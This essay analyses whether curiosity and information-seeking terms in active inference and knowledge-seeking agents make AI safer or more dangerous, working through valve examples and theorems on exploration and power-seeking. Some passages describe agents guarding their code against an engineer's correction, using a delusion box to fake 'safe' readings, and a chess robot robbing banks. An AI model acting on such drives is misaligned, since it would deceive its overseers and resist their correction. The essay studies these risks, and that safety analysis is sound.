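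Byrnes puts a similar condition on instrumental convergence. He traces it to preferences about the future, especially the future weeks, months or more away, because investments then have time to produce a net benefit. He thinks a powerful AI could have other kinds of preferences as well, since people do and human societies still developed science and a global economy.

Nick Bostrom's well-known statement of the thesis, which Thorstad sets out to challenge in *What power seeking theorems do not show*, has a related gap. Bostrom says that certain means would help with a wide range of goals, and infers that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. But a means can be helpful without being worth pursuing. The sensor, for example, would also help an agent with a single valve, but not by enough to justify the price.

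*Active Inference Agency Formalization, Metrics, and Convergence Assessments* (2026) tries to make the connection with active inference more exact. It goes through a list of supposedly convergent goals and tries to describe each in terms of curiosity or empowerment, which is the influence an agent's actions have on what happens next. It classes self-improvement and better technology under either one, and self-preservation under both together. It finds no goal on the list that can't be described this way, but acknowledges that nobody has a precise list. However, its agent has a separate term for empowerment, which standard expected free energy lacks. A curious agent also wouldn't necessarily adopt every goal that can be described as curiosity.

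In *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment*, Hayashi and Takahashi (2025) study AIXI, a mathematical ideal of a reward-seeking agent that considers every computable environment it might be in. They recast its planning as minimising expected free energy and argue that it would seek power as a direct result of its intrinsic drives, as well as to secure future reward. If they are right, even an AI built purely for scientific inquiry might try to increase its options. However, their proof concerns a version of AIXI that predicts its own actions, and the crucial term measures how far those predictions are from the best policy. The curiosity term instead measures information about the world, so the result does not directly apply to it.

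### Agents that want only information

If curiosity is hazardous, the hazard should be plainest in an agent that has no other goal. Laurent Orseau introduced such an agent in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* (2011). It resembles AIXI, but it aims to explore its world completely and in the best possible way, so nobody has to supply it with rewards. Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), define its utility as

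u(h) = −ρ(h)

where h is the history of the agent's actions and observations, and ρ(h) is the total prior probability of all the environments still consistent with that history. If the agent starts with eight equally probable environments and its observations eliminate six, ρ(h) falls from 1 to 0.25 and its utility rises from −1 to −0.25. The agent counts only the utility it will have a fixed number of steps from now, so it will put up with a dull stretch that leads to a larger discovery.

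This definition works when the environment is deterministic. But if chance plays a part, any improbable observation lowers ρ(h), even meaningless noise. In a 2013 interview for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence*, Orseau said the agent might stare at an untuned television forever.

Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *Universal knowledge-seeking agents for stochastic environments*, corrected the fault with an agent they named KL-KSA. Its reward, as Aslanides, Leike and Hutter, in *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2017), write it, is the reduction in the agent's uncertainty about which environment it is in:

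u = H(w before) − H(w after)

Here w is the agent's probability distribution over possible environments and H is its entropy, measured before and after the latest observation. If the agent knows that a coin is fair, a toss does not change w, so the agent receives no reward. An agent rewarded instead by the negative logarithm of each observation's probability would receive 0.69 for every toss. In a grid-world demonstration with one tile that produces random observations, agents rewarded for improbable observations got stuck on the noise, while KL-KSA ignored it and explored normally.

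On average, KL-KSA's reward equals the information it expects to gain about its environment, which is what the novelty term measures. An active inference agent would have the same objective if it had no preference among outcomes and were uncertain only about its model of the world. KL-KSA's indifference to noise therefore counts in favour of the curiosity term, as long as the agent knows that the noise is random.

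Orseau and colleagues report two other properties that seem to favour safety. KL-KSA learns to predict the consequences of actions it does not take, so it does not have to try every action to know what would happen. It also avoids actions that lead to inescapable traps because, in Orseau's account, it would observe the same things in a trap whatever it did. But a trap here means something that ends the agent's learning. An agent that wrecked the plant while studying it would not be trapped if it could still study other plants.

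Ring and Orseau also considered agents that could rewrite their observations before receiving them, using a device they call a delusion box. An agent that maximises reward would set the box to show the highest possible reward at every step. If rewards run from 0 to 1 and the agent otherwise averages 0.5, it would start doing so by the time it was two-thirds sure that the box existed. An agent with a fixed goal would also use the box, as would one that tries to predict its observations. Ring and Orseau argue that the knowledge-seeking agent would not use the box consistently, because it learns nothing from observations it wrote itself.

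An active inference agent's preferences usually concern its observations, so an agent that prefers to see a "safe" reading could feed itself a fake one. The curiosity term is a real advantage here because it counts against faking, but only by the amount of information the real readings offer. If a fake reading scores one nat better on the preferences at every step and a real one would yield 0.37 nats of information, the agent will keep using the fake reading.

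Next, Ring and Orseau supposed that the environment could alter the agent's code. The reward-maximising agent can then give itself full reward as long as its code stays intact, so it behaves like an agent whose only aim is to survive. The knowledge-seeking agent does not behave this way, because survival alone teaches it nothing. It must still prevent changes to its code to keep choosing informative actions, and the threat makes it somewhat more timid.

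Ring and Orseau conclude that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for an artificial general intelligence because it does what its design specifies and does not deceive itself. However, its utility function contains nothing about people, and it has to guard against its environment, which would include an engineer trying to correct its code. The argument that the agent does not deceive itself therefore also supports the worry that it would try to keep itself running, though most of Ring and Orseau's results are informal arguments rather than theorems.

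Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, proved a theorem about reward-seeking agents that explore enough to guarantee that, in any computable environment, they eventually act as well as possible from wherever they have ended up. Assuming the true environment never offers near-maximal reward forever, such an agent is, with probability 1, either destroyed or left unable to reach its own destruction. For an advanced agent, the second outcome would mean a great loss of capacity.

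The proof depends on the agent having to keep trying everything. Even if something has failed many times, trying it again might lead to maximal reward from then on, and an agent that had stopped trying would miss it. If each attempt has a 1% chance of destroying the agent, its chance of surviving 500 attempts is about 0.7%, and further attempts reduce it towards zero. Two of the agents covered by the theorem, BayesExp and Inq, explore by maximising expected information gain, as a knowledge-seeking agent does.

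An active inference agent does not have that guarantee, so the theorem does not apply to it. It can decide that an experiment is not worth the risk. AIXI can do the same, and Cohen and colleagues give an example in which an agent similar to AIXI has a safe action worth 0.5 and another that might one day yield 1. After one failed test at step 100, the chance that the second action will ever yield 1 is 1 in 103. Another test is then worth at most 0.46, so the agent stops exploring, which they consider reasonable. A curiosity term makes the agent less likely to stop, by an amount that depends on how much it still expects to learn.

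A proposed agent called Mentee still calculates information gain but leaves the exploring to a mentor, who could be a person. The more Mentee expects to learn, the more likely it is to hand over control. In the long run it performs at least as well as the mentor, and the probability that it defers falls to zero. In a simple simulated environment with a trap, it outperformed both a weak mentor and existing agents that explore for themselves. Its safety while exploring depends on the mentor, whom the designer must trust not to cause the disaster that reckless exploration would have caused.

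## The case that any capable agent seeks information anyway

An agent that plans well seeks whatever information would help it decide, so it would ask questions and look for better sensors even without a curiosity term. The arguments so far have mostly compared a curious agent with one that has no interest in information, which may be the wrong comparison. If good planning already leads an agent to seek information, the curiosity term changes less than its defenders or critics suppose, and much of the agent's caution and much of its danger come from competent planning.

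The best-known texts on instrumental convergence contain little about information. The strongest support for the claim that any capable agent seeks information comes from an older theorem in decision theory.

### Information in the literature on instrumental convergence

AI researcher Steve Omohundro started this literature with a paper he presented in 2008. Its abstract, posted as *Paper on the Basic AI Drives* (2007), predicts that self-improving systems will protect themselves and their goals, acquire resources and use them efficiently. In his talk on the paper, *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), Omohundro said that having more resources helps with almost any goal, and he listed them as space, time, free energy and matter, without including information.

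Omohundro added information-seeking later, in *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013). By a drive he means a tendency that a system will act on unless something explicitly contradicts it. He imagines a robot that cares only about winning at chess and argues that it would break into computers and rob banks to play better. He expects such systems to "acquire information through trading, spying, breaking in, or through better sensors". He gives this claim one sentence and no separate argument, so it presumably rests on the case for acquiring resources in general.

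Bostrom (2012) makes a more careful case in *The Superintelligent Will*. He expects agents to value many kinds of information because it improves their decisions, but he lists exceptions. An agent with reliable expert advice may have little need for knowledge of its own. Knowledge also takes time to acquire and space to store, and an agent may even have a goal that involves staying ignorant of something. Bostrom dislikes the word "drive" because it suggests an inner tug. He points out that people file tax returns to avoid trouble, and nobody would say they have a drive to do it. On this view, an ordinary planner gathers information because it serves other goals, whereas an active inference agent has something closer to a real drive.

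In a footnote, Bostrom gives the standard definition of the value of information as the expected payoff of the best decision made with the information minus that of the best decision made without it. Information that will never affect a decision has zero value by this definition. He adds that the definition assumes knowledge has no value for its own sake, which is false for an agent with a curiosity term.

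Even a planner without a built-in curiosity term can keep seeking information after it has met its goal. Bostrom imagines an agent whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it could check that it counted correctly, then check again, and go on acquiring resources for further tests. Each test is worth less than the one before, but the agent has no reason to stop unless testing has some downside or it has something better to do.

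Benson-Tilsen and Soares later treated the argument mathematically in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (2016). They divide a model universe into regions and let the agent spend resources in each. Suppose the agent doesn't care what happens in one region, but can extract resources there without using up what it puts in. If those resources would let it achieve more elsewhere than it could without any outside resources, then every optimal strategy exploits the region. The result still holds if the agent cares a little about the region, as long as the region matters less to it than what it stands to gain.

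This theorem doesn't cover information, because the agent already knows how every region responds to every action and has nothing to learn. Benson-Tilsen and Soares describe it as "more or less omniscient". They leave information to future research, where they suggest that agents with limited computing power might want to learn logical truths that are hard to compute. (Their definition of a resource is broad enough to include a password, which makes new actions possible. It leaves out the kind of information the agent at the valve needs, which is about whether an action already open to it is a good idea.)

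### Why free information never lowers the expected payoff

The statistician I. J. Good supplied a more general argument in 1967. He proved that an ideal decision maker who can look at some evidence for free before choosing never expects to do worse by looking. Wei proves the same thing for a single decision as part of his analysis of active inference. Let b(s) be the agent's belief about the state, b(s|o) its belief after observing o, and R(s,a) the payoff of action a in state s. Then

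Σₒ P(o) maxₐ Σₛ b(s|o) R(s,a) ≥ maxₐ Σₛ b(s) R(s,a)

The left side is the expected payoff of looking before choosing, and the right side is the expected payoff of choosing immediately. The difference is the value of the information.

To prove this, let a* be the best action without the evidence. Whatever the agent observes, it can still choose a*, so its best choice after looking is at least as good as a* according to its new belief. The possible new beliefs, weighted by the probability of the observations that lead to them, average out to the original belief, so the expected payoff of a* is the same as before. The expected payoff of choosing after looking therefore cannot be lower. It is strictly higher if some possible observation would make another action better than a*, and otherwise the information has no value.

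The theorem has several conditions:

- Looking must be free. If it has a cost, the agent has to weigh the cost against the value.
- The agent must update by Bayes' rule and then choose the action with the highest expected payoff, and it must expect to do so.
- Looking must not change the situation. A buyer who asks for a second survey of a house may lead the seller to expect a higher offer, and could do worse for having asked.
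- The agent must not value knowledge or ignorance in itself.

The result also concerns the payoff the agent expects under its own model. An agent that trusts a bad adviser can expect to gain from advice that, on average, makes it worse off. The theorem applies no matter whose interests the payoff represents, including those of a thief deciding whether to watch a house before breaking in.

### The valve without curiosity

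In the original valve example, an agent without curiosity had no reason to ask the supervisor, because no answer could have led to a reward. Suppose now that opening a safe valve gives a reward of 2, while opening an unsafe one still gives −5 and asking a question still gives −0.1. Opening the valve without asking has an expected reward of half of 2 minus half of 5, or −1.5, and waiting has an expected reward of 0.

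The agent can also ask first and open the valve only if the supervisor answers "safe". It expects that answer half the time. The valve is then safe with probability 0.9, so opening it is worth 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 5 = 1.3. With a deduction of 0.1 for asking, the whole plan is worth 0.5 × 1.3 − 0.1 = 0.55, so an agent with no curiosity term asks. Before that deduction, the answer is worth 0.65 to the agent.

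If the agent can keep asking independent supervisors, the best strategy is to ask until one answer leads the other by two, then open the valve or leave it alone accordingly. This strategy is worth 0.71 on average. The curious agent followed the same rule earlier, with the same 0.6% chance of opening an unsafe valve. A planner that wants to open safe valves and avoid unsafe ones will therefore question supervisors just as carefully without built-in curiosity.

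The hazards also arise without built-in curiosity. A reading from the sensor that is right 99% of the time would be worth 0.965 to this agent, 0.315 more than one supervisor's answer. The curious agent in the earlier example would accept an extra penalty of at most 0.27 for the better source. If the agent without curiosity had 16 valves to check and could consult either the sensor or one supervisor about each, it would accept a one-off penalty of 5 to get the sensor. The curious agent needed 19 valves before it would accept that penalty.

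Mistaken trust does as much damage here. If the supervisors are right 60% of the time instead of 90%, an agent that asks once and follows the advice loses 0.5 on average, so it would have done better to leave the valve alone.

These calculations assume that the agent can plan to "ask, and then open the valve if the answer is 'safe'", which the simulated mice in the T-maze could not do. If the utility-maximising mouse had been able to consider "visit the cue, then enter the arm it indicates", it would have given that plan an expected utility of 6 and every blind plan 0, so it would have gone to the cue without any reward for information. The experiment therefore shows that curiosity helps an agent whose plans are too rigid, but not that an agent needs curiosity to explore.

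### Expected free energy as an approximation

Wei, a researcher at VERSES, makes this point mathematically. He treats each agent's problem as one in which the current "state" is the agent's belief, and each action moves it from one belief to another. This puts an active inference agent and an ordinary reward-maximising agent in the same framework. He compares three planners with the same preferences and the same correct model of the world:

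- The optimal planner maximises its preferences alone, and takes into account that later observations will change its belief and its choices.
- The open-loop planner also maximises its preferences alone, but it plans as though it would never observe anything again.
- The expected free energy planner makes the same mistake about later observations, but adds the information gain of each step to its reward.

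In symbols, the long-run value Q of taking action a with belief b is

Optimal: Q(b,a) = R(b,a) + γ Σₒ P(o|b,a) V(b after a and o)

Open-loop: Q(b,a) = R(b,a) + γ V(b after a)

Expected free energy: Q(b,a) = R(b,a) + IG(b,a) + γ V(b after a)

Here R(b,a) is the expected reward, IG(b,a) is the information gain, and V(b) is the value of the best action at belief b. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards. All three planners observe the world as they go, update their beliefs and choose again, and they differ only in what they assume while planning.

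The valve example shows what the curiosity term compensates for. If each planner has two moves and no discounting, the open-loop planner values "ask, then open" at −1.6 and "ask, then wait" at −0.1, so it waits without asking and earns nothing. The optimal planner asks, opens the valve if the answer is "safe", and earns 0.55 on average.

The expected free energy planner cannot account for how an answer would help it choose, but its score rewards information anyway. Its best plan is to ask twice, which scores 0.54. It asks once, receives the answer and plans again. If the answer is "safe", opening the valve now scores highest, so it does that. If the answer is "unsafe", it asks again, because another answer would yield 0.15 nats and the penalty for asking is only 0.1. This second question is useless because it is the agent's last move, so the answer cannot affect any later action. The planner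 earns 0.50 on average, so curiosity recovers most of what the open-loop planner loses, although the second question wastes a little.

Wei connects the two quantities with an inequality. In a single decision, the value of an observation is at most

R_max × √(2 × IG)

where R_max is the size of the largest possible reward or penalty. In a longer problem, he divides this limit by 1 − γ. An observation that tells the agent nothing can't improve its decisions, and one that tells it little can improve them only by a limited amount. This gives a planner that ignores the value of later observations some reason to use information gain as a substitute.

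But the inequality sets only an upper limit on value. The limit for a supervisor's answer about the valve is 5 × √(2 × 0.37), or 4.3, but the answer is actually worth 0.65. A piece of information could have a large gain and no value and still satisfy the inequality.

### How much the regret bound establishes

Wei's main theorem concerns regret, the amount of reward a planner loses on average compared with the optimal planner. He proves that

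Regret of the open-loop planner ≤ ε/(1 − γ) + (C + 1) γ R_max I/(1 − γ)²

Regret of the expected free energy planner ≤ the same amount − (C + 1) I/(1 − γ)

I is the average information gain per step under the optimal planner. ε measures how much the other planner misjudges the optimal planner's actions. C is the largest factor by which the other planner reaches any combination of belief and action more often than the optimal planner does. The curiosity term lowers the bound, and lowers it further when there is more to learn.

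Wei calls these bounds conservative, and an example shows how conservative they are. If the largest reward or penalty is 5, the discount factor is 0.9, the information gain is 2 nats per step, and C is 1, its smallest possible value, then the first bound is 1,800 and the second is 1,760, leaving aside ε. But with these rewards, no two planners can differ by more than 100 in total discounted reward, so neither bound rules anything out. Even when the bounds are tighter, a smaller upper bound on regret does not prove that the regret itself is smaller. The theorem is therefore better evidence for why curiosity can help than for how much.

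It also depends on assumptions that many problems would not satisfy. Wei assumes that the expected free energy planner misjudges the optimal planner's actions no more than the open-loop planner does, which seems reasonable if both curiosity and optimal planning lead an agent to seek information. He also assumes that every step yields at least 2 nats of information, about as much as learning which of eight equally likely possibilities is true. Learning everything about the valve yields only 0.69 nats in total.

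He chose the figure of 2 partly for mathematical convenience, because √(2x) is no larger than x only when x is at least 2. He acknowledges that in many practical problems the agent's uncertainty disappears within a few steps. In those cases, the three planners end up behaving similarly, which further supports the view that the curiosity term changes little.

The remaining assumption, about preferences, is that an observation increases the agent's expected reward by more, on average, than it reduces the information left to gain. When the supervisor answers "safe", the expected payoff of opening the valve rises by 2.8, from −1.5 to 1.3. The information the agent would gain from opening it falls by 0.37 nats, from 0.69 to 0.33, so the assumption holds. If every payoff were a tenth as large, the increase would be 0.28 and the assumption would fail. Wei advises making the differences in reward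 large enough, since the designer usually won't know in advance how the optimal planner would behave.

This assumption is meant to keep the agent from getting distracted, and Wei proves a result that explains why it might get distracted. For an ordinary planner, the best achievable reward is a convex function of its belief, so on average it does at least as well with more certainty. Adding information gain makes the immediate reward concave. The curiosity part is greatest when the agent is unsure, as we saw at the valve, where repeated answers brought shrinking gains. Wei infers that the agent "may be driven to collect more information" at the expense of its task. His proof establishes the shape of the reward, but whether an agent gets distracted depends on its surroundings and the strength of its preferences.

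A designer can adjust that strength by multiplying all rewards by a number λ, which has the same effect as setting the curiosity weight β to 1/λ. In the two-move valve problem, any weight between 0.28 and 0.68 makes the expected free energy planner act exactly like the optimal planner. With a lower weight it never asks a question, and with the standard weight of 1 it asks the useless second question. To find this range, the designer needs to know how informative the answers are and how much reward is lost by asking. A designer who knew that much about every problem the agent would face might not need the approximation.

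### Planners that foresee their own learning

The curiosity term makes up for a mistake that not every active inference planner makes. In 2021, Friston and several colleagues introduced sophisticated inference, a version of active inference in which the agent plans with the beliefs it would hold after each possible observation. This agent can therefore take into account that an answer would help it choose, but it still adds the information gain to its reward.

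Such an agent counts the same information twice, once for improving the decision and once for its own sake. Suppose it can ask the supervisor one question before deciding whether to open the valve. A planner without curiosity would give up at most 0.65 to ask. The sophisticated agent would give up as much as 1.18, made up of the same 0.65, another 0.37 for the information in the answer, and 0.16 for what it expects to learn if it goes on to open the valve. If asking meant giving up 1, it would ask and end up 0.35 worse off on average than if it had waited. The planner without curiosity would give up no more than 1 even to know the valve's condition for certain.

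Wei therefore says that we can no longer regard this version as an approximation to the optimal planner, though it would be the optimal planner without the information gain. He also suggests a more sympathetic reading, in which the agent is optimal by a different standard that values information as well as reward, as the designer of a scientific experiment might. On that reading, giving up 1 unit of reward for the answer is not a mistake, but the agent's designer must want it to make that trade.

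A planner can also make the opposite mistake to the open-loop planner's and assume that it will soon know everything. A common shortcut called QMDP calculates what each action would be worth if the agent could see the true state from the next step onwards. At the valve, such a planner assigns no value to asking whether the valve is safe, because it assumes it will find out without asking. It therefore waits for information that never arrives. Wei shows that one way of writing out expected free energy over several steps reduces to this shortcut. Whether an agent that uses expected free energy will seek information therefore depends on how its designer has defined the predictions that go into the score.

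The claim that any capable agent seeks information thus applies only to agents that can plan around what they will learn, and this kind of planning takes a lot of computation. With three possible actions and two possible answers at each step, there are 243 fixed sequences of five actions, but about 600 trillion plans that specify what to do after every possible series of answers. Good algorithms avoid listing them all, but the difficulty still grows quickly, so an agent with limited computing power may do better with a simple bonus for information. (Wei cautions that information gain can itself take a lot of computation.) Curiosity should therefore contribute less to good decisions as an agent's planning improves.

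### Information that changes no decision

Better planning makes curiosity less necessary, but a curious agent that plans well still has different goals from an agent without curiosity. An ordinary planner values information in proportion to the payoffs that depend on it. If every payoff at the valve were 100 times larger, the supervisor's answer would be worth 65, and the 0.37 nats of information would add little to its value for the curious agent. If every payoff were 100 times smaller, the answer would be worth 0.0065, and the curious agent would seek it almost entirely out of curiosity. A curious agent with strong preferences therefore behaves much like an ordinary planner only when something important depends on the answer.

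The two measures can also disagree about information on the same subject:

| Information about the valve | Gain (nats) | Value to a planner without curiosity |
|---|---|---|
| One answer from a supervisor who is right 70% of the time | 0.08 | 0 |
| One answer from a supervisor who is right 90% of the time | 0.37 | 0.65 |
| One reading from a sensor that is right 99% of the time | 0.64 | 0.97 |
| Certain knowledge | 0.69 | 1.00 |
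| Certain knowledge, when nobody can open the valve | 0.69 | 0 |

The 70% supervisor's answer is relevant to the decision but not reliable enough to change it. After an answer of "safe", opening the valve would be worth 0.7 × 2 − 0.3 × 5, or −0.1, so the agent would wait whatever the supervisor said. One such answer is therefore worth nothing to an ordinary planner, though several together might be useful. The curious agent would sacrifice up to 0.08 in value for a single answer.

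However, an agent can rarely be sure that a piece of information will never be useful. The plant's personnel files aren't directly relevant to the valve, but they might show which supervisors are reliable, and then even a planner without curiosity would want to read them. An agent with broad goals and a long future can imagine a use for almost any information. If learning and storage take few enough resources, it will collect nearly as much as a curious agent would, even without built-in curiosity. The difference between the two is easier to see when their task is narrow and has a clear end.

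Suppose an engineer welds the valve shut. The planner without curiosity stops asking the supervisor because it no longer has any use for her answer. The curious agent still interrupts her, despite the penalty of 0.1, because learning her opinion of the valve yields the same 0.37 nats as before.

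## Whether the agent is drawn to all uncertainty, and for how long

The interruptions at the welded valve would soon stop, because each answer leaves the curious agent with less to learn. This supports the view that curiosity is safe, since a drive that weakens as the agent learns can do only limited harm. Critics imagine an agent that always finds something else to investigate. Who is right depends on what the agent is uncertain about and whether anything renews that uncertainty.

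### Noise and ignorance

A driver who wants to overtake may not know whether another car is coming up from behind, but can find out by looking in the mirror. *Resolving uncertainty on the fly*, which models driving as active inference, gives this as an example of uncertainty that an action can resolve. Researchers call such uncertainty reducible, or epistemic. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) contrasts it with irreducible, or aleatoric, uncertainty, such as a sensor's random error, which remains however much data the agent collects.

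Only reducible uncertainty adds to epistemic value. Suppose a screen has 100 pixels, and each turns black or white at random every second. The agent can't predict the picture, so its predicted observation has an entropy of 69.3 nats. But knowing everything about the state of the world would not help it predict the picture, so the ambiguity is also 69.3 nats. The information gain is the entropy minus the ambiguity, which is zero.

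An agent that sought surprise would be strongly drawn to the same screen. Elmoznino, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026), in *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?*, prove that an ideal predictor's expected surprise is the information it gains about how its environment works plus the entropy of the noise. The noise part does not shrink as the agent learns, so the screen would keep yielding 69.3 nats of surprise a second. This is the "noisy TV" problem, which Orseau found in his first knowledge-seeking agent.

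The agent can learn from the screen until it has worked out that the screen is random. Suppose a single pixel has been white so far, and the agent thinks the pixel is equally likely to be permanently white or to change at random. The next look gives the agent 0.22 nats of information on average. If the pixel turns black, the agent knows it is random and has no further reason to watch. If it stays white, the agent becomes more confident that it always will, and expects to learn less from looking again.

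Real agents have to learn this distinction from experience. *Intrinsic Rewards for Exploration without Harm from Observational Noise* (Tinker, Doya and Tani, 2024) tested whether a neural network could. The researchers simulated a small robot in a maze with two exits. The near exit gave a reward of 1, and the far one gave 0 or 10 with equal probability. In some runs, the walls by the near exit changed colour at random on every step. They trained 360 agents of each of six types. Agents rewarded for prediction errors did significantly worse when the walls changed, and some of them went round in circles looking at the colours. The changing walls did not harm agents rewarded for how far an observation moved their beliefs about hidden states.

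That is good evidence that a learned approximation can ignore meaningless noise, at least in a simple maze. The designers also capped the curiosity reward at 1 per step, which would have limited the effect if the network had counted some of the noise as information.

Some active inference agents even avoid noise. In *Hierarchical Active Inference using Successor Representations* (2026), an agent takes a longer route to its goal to avoid a room with unreliable observations, and returns to the short route when the noise in the room falls to the level elsewhere. The agent's score combines the reward of each state with the entropy of the noise there, so noise can only lower the score. A version with preferences over observations would not penalise the random screen in this way, because the entropy of the predicted picture offsets the ambiguity.

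### Randomness in the world

The screen scores zero because the agent's model treats the randomness as noise in what the agent sees. If the model instead treated the picture as a hidden state of the world that changes at random and that the agent can observe exactly, each new picture would be new information. Looking at the screen would then yield 69.3 nats every second indefinitely.

Kandemir and Çelikok (2026), in *What Information Buys in Active Inference*, show that this follows from the standard formula. When an agent sees the state exactly, its expected information about states equals the entropy of the state it predicts, which is zero only if the agent can predict the next state with certainty. They prove that an agent with this term can keep losing reward at a steady rate even if it already knows every probability and every reward in its environment, because it still gains information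 from seeing what happens next.

This could easily arise with something as simple as a coin. If each toss carries a penalty of 0.1 and the agent's model includes the side the coin lands on, each toss yields 0.69 nats of information, which outweighs the penalty, so the agent will toss the coin indefinitely. The corrected design of Orseau and colleagues avoids this by rewarding only information about fixed features of the environment. An active inference designer could get the same result by keeping the novelty term and dropping the one for information about current states, but then the agent would not be curious about whether the valve is safe today.

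So the claim that active inference agents ignore noise is true for novelty. For information about states, it is true only when the model treats the randomness as observation noise, and the formula does not determine whether it should.

### A ceiling on what one question can yield

If the question stays fixed, there is a limit to how much the agent can expect to learn about it. Averaged over the possible observations, the information gain from each one equals the expected fall in the entropy of the agent's belief. When the gains from a series of observations are added together, the intermediate entropies cancel, leaving

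total expected gain = H(belief at the start) − E[H(belief at the end)] ≤ H(belief at the start)

The inequality holds because the entropy of a belief over separate possibilities can't fall below zero. For the valve, the total expected gain can't exceed 0.69 nats. If the agent asked three supervisors regardless of their answers, the expected gains would be 0.37, 0.15 and 0.08 nats, and all later answers together could add less than 0.1.

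The ceiling also limits how often the agent will act on its curiosity. If it asks only when the expected gain exceeds the penalty of 0.1, it can ask at most 0.69/0.1, or about seven, questions on average. It asks 2.4 on average because it stops when one answer leads by two. The total gain in a single run can exceed the ceiling. For example, four answers that alternate between "safe" and "unsafe" push the belief back and forth and yield 1.76 nats in total, but this happens less than 2% of the time.

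In *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019) prove a version of this result for Inq, the reward-seeking agent that explores more often when it expects to learn more. Inq is a much more general agent, which starts by giving every computable environment some probability, but they choose these probabilities so that the total entropy is finite. Inq therefore has only a finite amount to learn, and its probability of exploring falls to zero.

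An agent can explore less and less often without ever stopping. Cohen and colleagues point out that an agent that explores with probability 1/t at step t will do so infinitely often. It would explore about 14 times in its first million steps and only about seven more times by its billionth. But an agent that weighs expected information gain against a fixed penalty for exploring stops altogether once the gain stays below the penalty.

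The ceiling may also be too high to matter. A million independent yes-or-no questions can hold 693,000 nats of information, and an agent may not live long enough to answer them all. Kandemir and Çelikok construct an environment in which an agent that is curious about how states produce observations prefers a worse action because it leads to many distinct observations. If the environment has more than about twice as many states as the agent has episodes, the agent loses reward this way for its whole life.

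### Questions that do not run out

The derivation assumes that the agent knows all the possible answers at the start. An agent that invents new hypotheses raises the limit on how much it can expect to learn. Suppose it has concluded that the pixel is random, but then thinks of a formula that might be generating the sequence and gives it a probability of 1%. Watching the pixel is then worth up to 0.056 nats again. That is a small amount, but an agent that thought of a new formula every day would keep having a reason to watch.

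Some designs already include curiosity about hypotheses. *Active inference and artificial reasoning* (Friston, Da Costa and colleagues, 2025) adds a third kind of information gain to expected free energy, for information about which of several models is correct. An agent that starts with 1,000 equally plausible models can gain at most ln 1,000, or 6.9 nats, of this information. The paper leaves open how an agent should come up with the models, and an agent that kept adding new ones would have no fixed limit.

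Friston and colleagues also describe how to switch curiosity off. Their agent adopts a model once it is at least e¹⁶ times as probable as the alternatives combined. The designer can then multiply the agent's counts of past experience by a large number such as 512 "to suppress novelty seeking". For a lever with ten counts on each of two effects, this reduces the novelty of another pull from 0.02 nats to about 0.00005. But the added counts represent experience the agent never had. If the lever later behaved differently, the agent would need thousands of pulls to revise its beliefs, and it would have almost no curiosity to prompt them.

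Curiosity also returns when the world changes. In the simulations by Friston and colleagues, an agent sees three coloured balls one at a time and has to choose a colour according to a rule. In one trial, it looked at the centre ball and then at the left one, which showed that the answer was red. While still choosing red, it also looked at the right ball, whose colour had no bearing on the answer. It then had nothing left to discover, but the next trial brought new balls. If all colours are equally likely, each trial provides another 3.3 nats of information to gain.

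Suppose the valve has a 1% chance each day of switching from safe to unsafe or back, and the agent has a perfect gauge that carries a penalty of 0.1 per reading. After one reading, another would yield 0.056 nats a day later, 0.097 after two days and 0.133 after three. Only the last exceeds the penalty, so the agent reads the gauge every third day for as long as it runs. One would want this steady checking from an inspector, but the agent would be just as persistent towards any other changing fact in its model, including facts outside its job.

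People change more than valves do. *Intention Inference Under Execution Noise* (2026) describes an active inference agent in a repeated social dilemma where players sometimes make moves they didn't intend. The agent treats these errors as noise with a known rate and tries to learn how the other player responds. It can eventually learn nearly everything about a player who sticks to one rule, but it has something new to learn if the player changes the rule, perhaps because of something the agent did. Cohen and colleagues observe that a person in conversation never returns to the same state. An agent with a detailed model of people would therefore always have a reason to watch them or talk to them.

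### Measuring a continuous quantity

The remaining exception is that an agent can always measure a continuous quantity more precisely, even without new ideas or a changing world.

Suppose an agent wants to know the pressure in a pipe. Its belief follows a bell curve, and each measurement has random error with the same variance as that initial belief. After n measurements, the variance of the belief is 1/(1 + n) of what it was. The entropy of a bell curve falls by half the logarithm of the factor by which its variance shrinks, so the total information is

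½ ln(1 + n)

| Measurements so far | Total information (nats) | Information from the next measurement (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.35 |
| 1 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 1.20 | 0.044 |
| 49 | 1.96 | 0.0099 |
| 100 | 2.31 | 0.0049 |
| 10,000 | 4.61 | 0.00005 |

The total information gain has no ceiling, because the entropy of a continuous belief can fall indefinitely, but the gains shrink quickly. If each measurement costs 0.01, the 50th would yield slightly less than it costs, so the agent stops after 49. With a cost of 0.001 it would stop after 499, and with no cost it would never stop. A designer who wants the measuring to end therefore has to make sure that the agent's preferences include a cost for it.

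Novelty follows the same pattern, because the probabilities in the agent's own model are continuous quantities. Kandemir and Çelikok prove that the novelty of an action falls at least roughly as fast as 1/n, where n is the number of times the agent has tried it, and that total novelty grows no faster than the logarithm of the number of episodes. Their upper limit on the total is less than twice as high for a million episodes as for a thousand.

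Kandemir and Çelikok consider this a defect because the curiosity fades before the agent has learned enough, although the fading looks reassuring to anyone worried about endless experiments. The typical error in an estimate falls with the square root of the number of trials, so after 100 trials it is still about a tenth of its original size, while the novelty is about a hundredth. An agent that has had bad luck with the best action may then see too little novelty in it to try it again. In an environment with four states and two actions, an agent that always takes the highest-scoring action has at least a 1 in 24 chance of giving up on the best action for good.

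The proposed remedy is to reward the square root of novelty, scaled by how much is at stake, so that curiosity fades no faster than the error it is supposed to correct. This makes the agent better at noticing its mistakes, but it also makes the agent experiment for longer, and it seems hard to get the first effect without the second.

### Uncertainty about a successor

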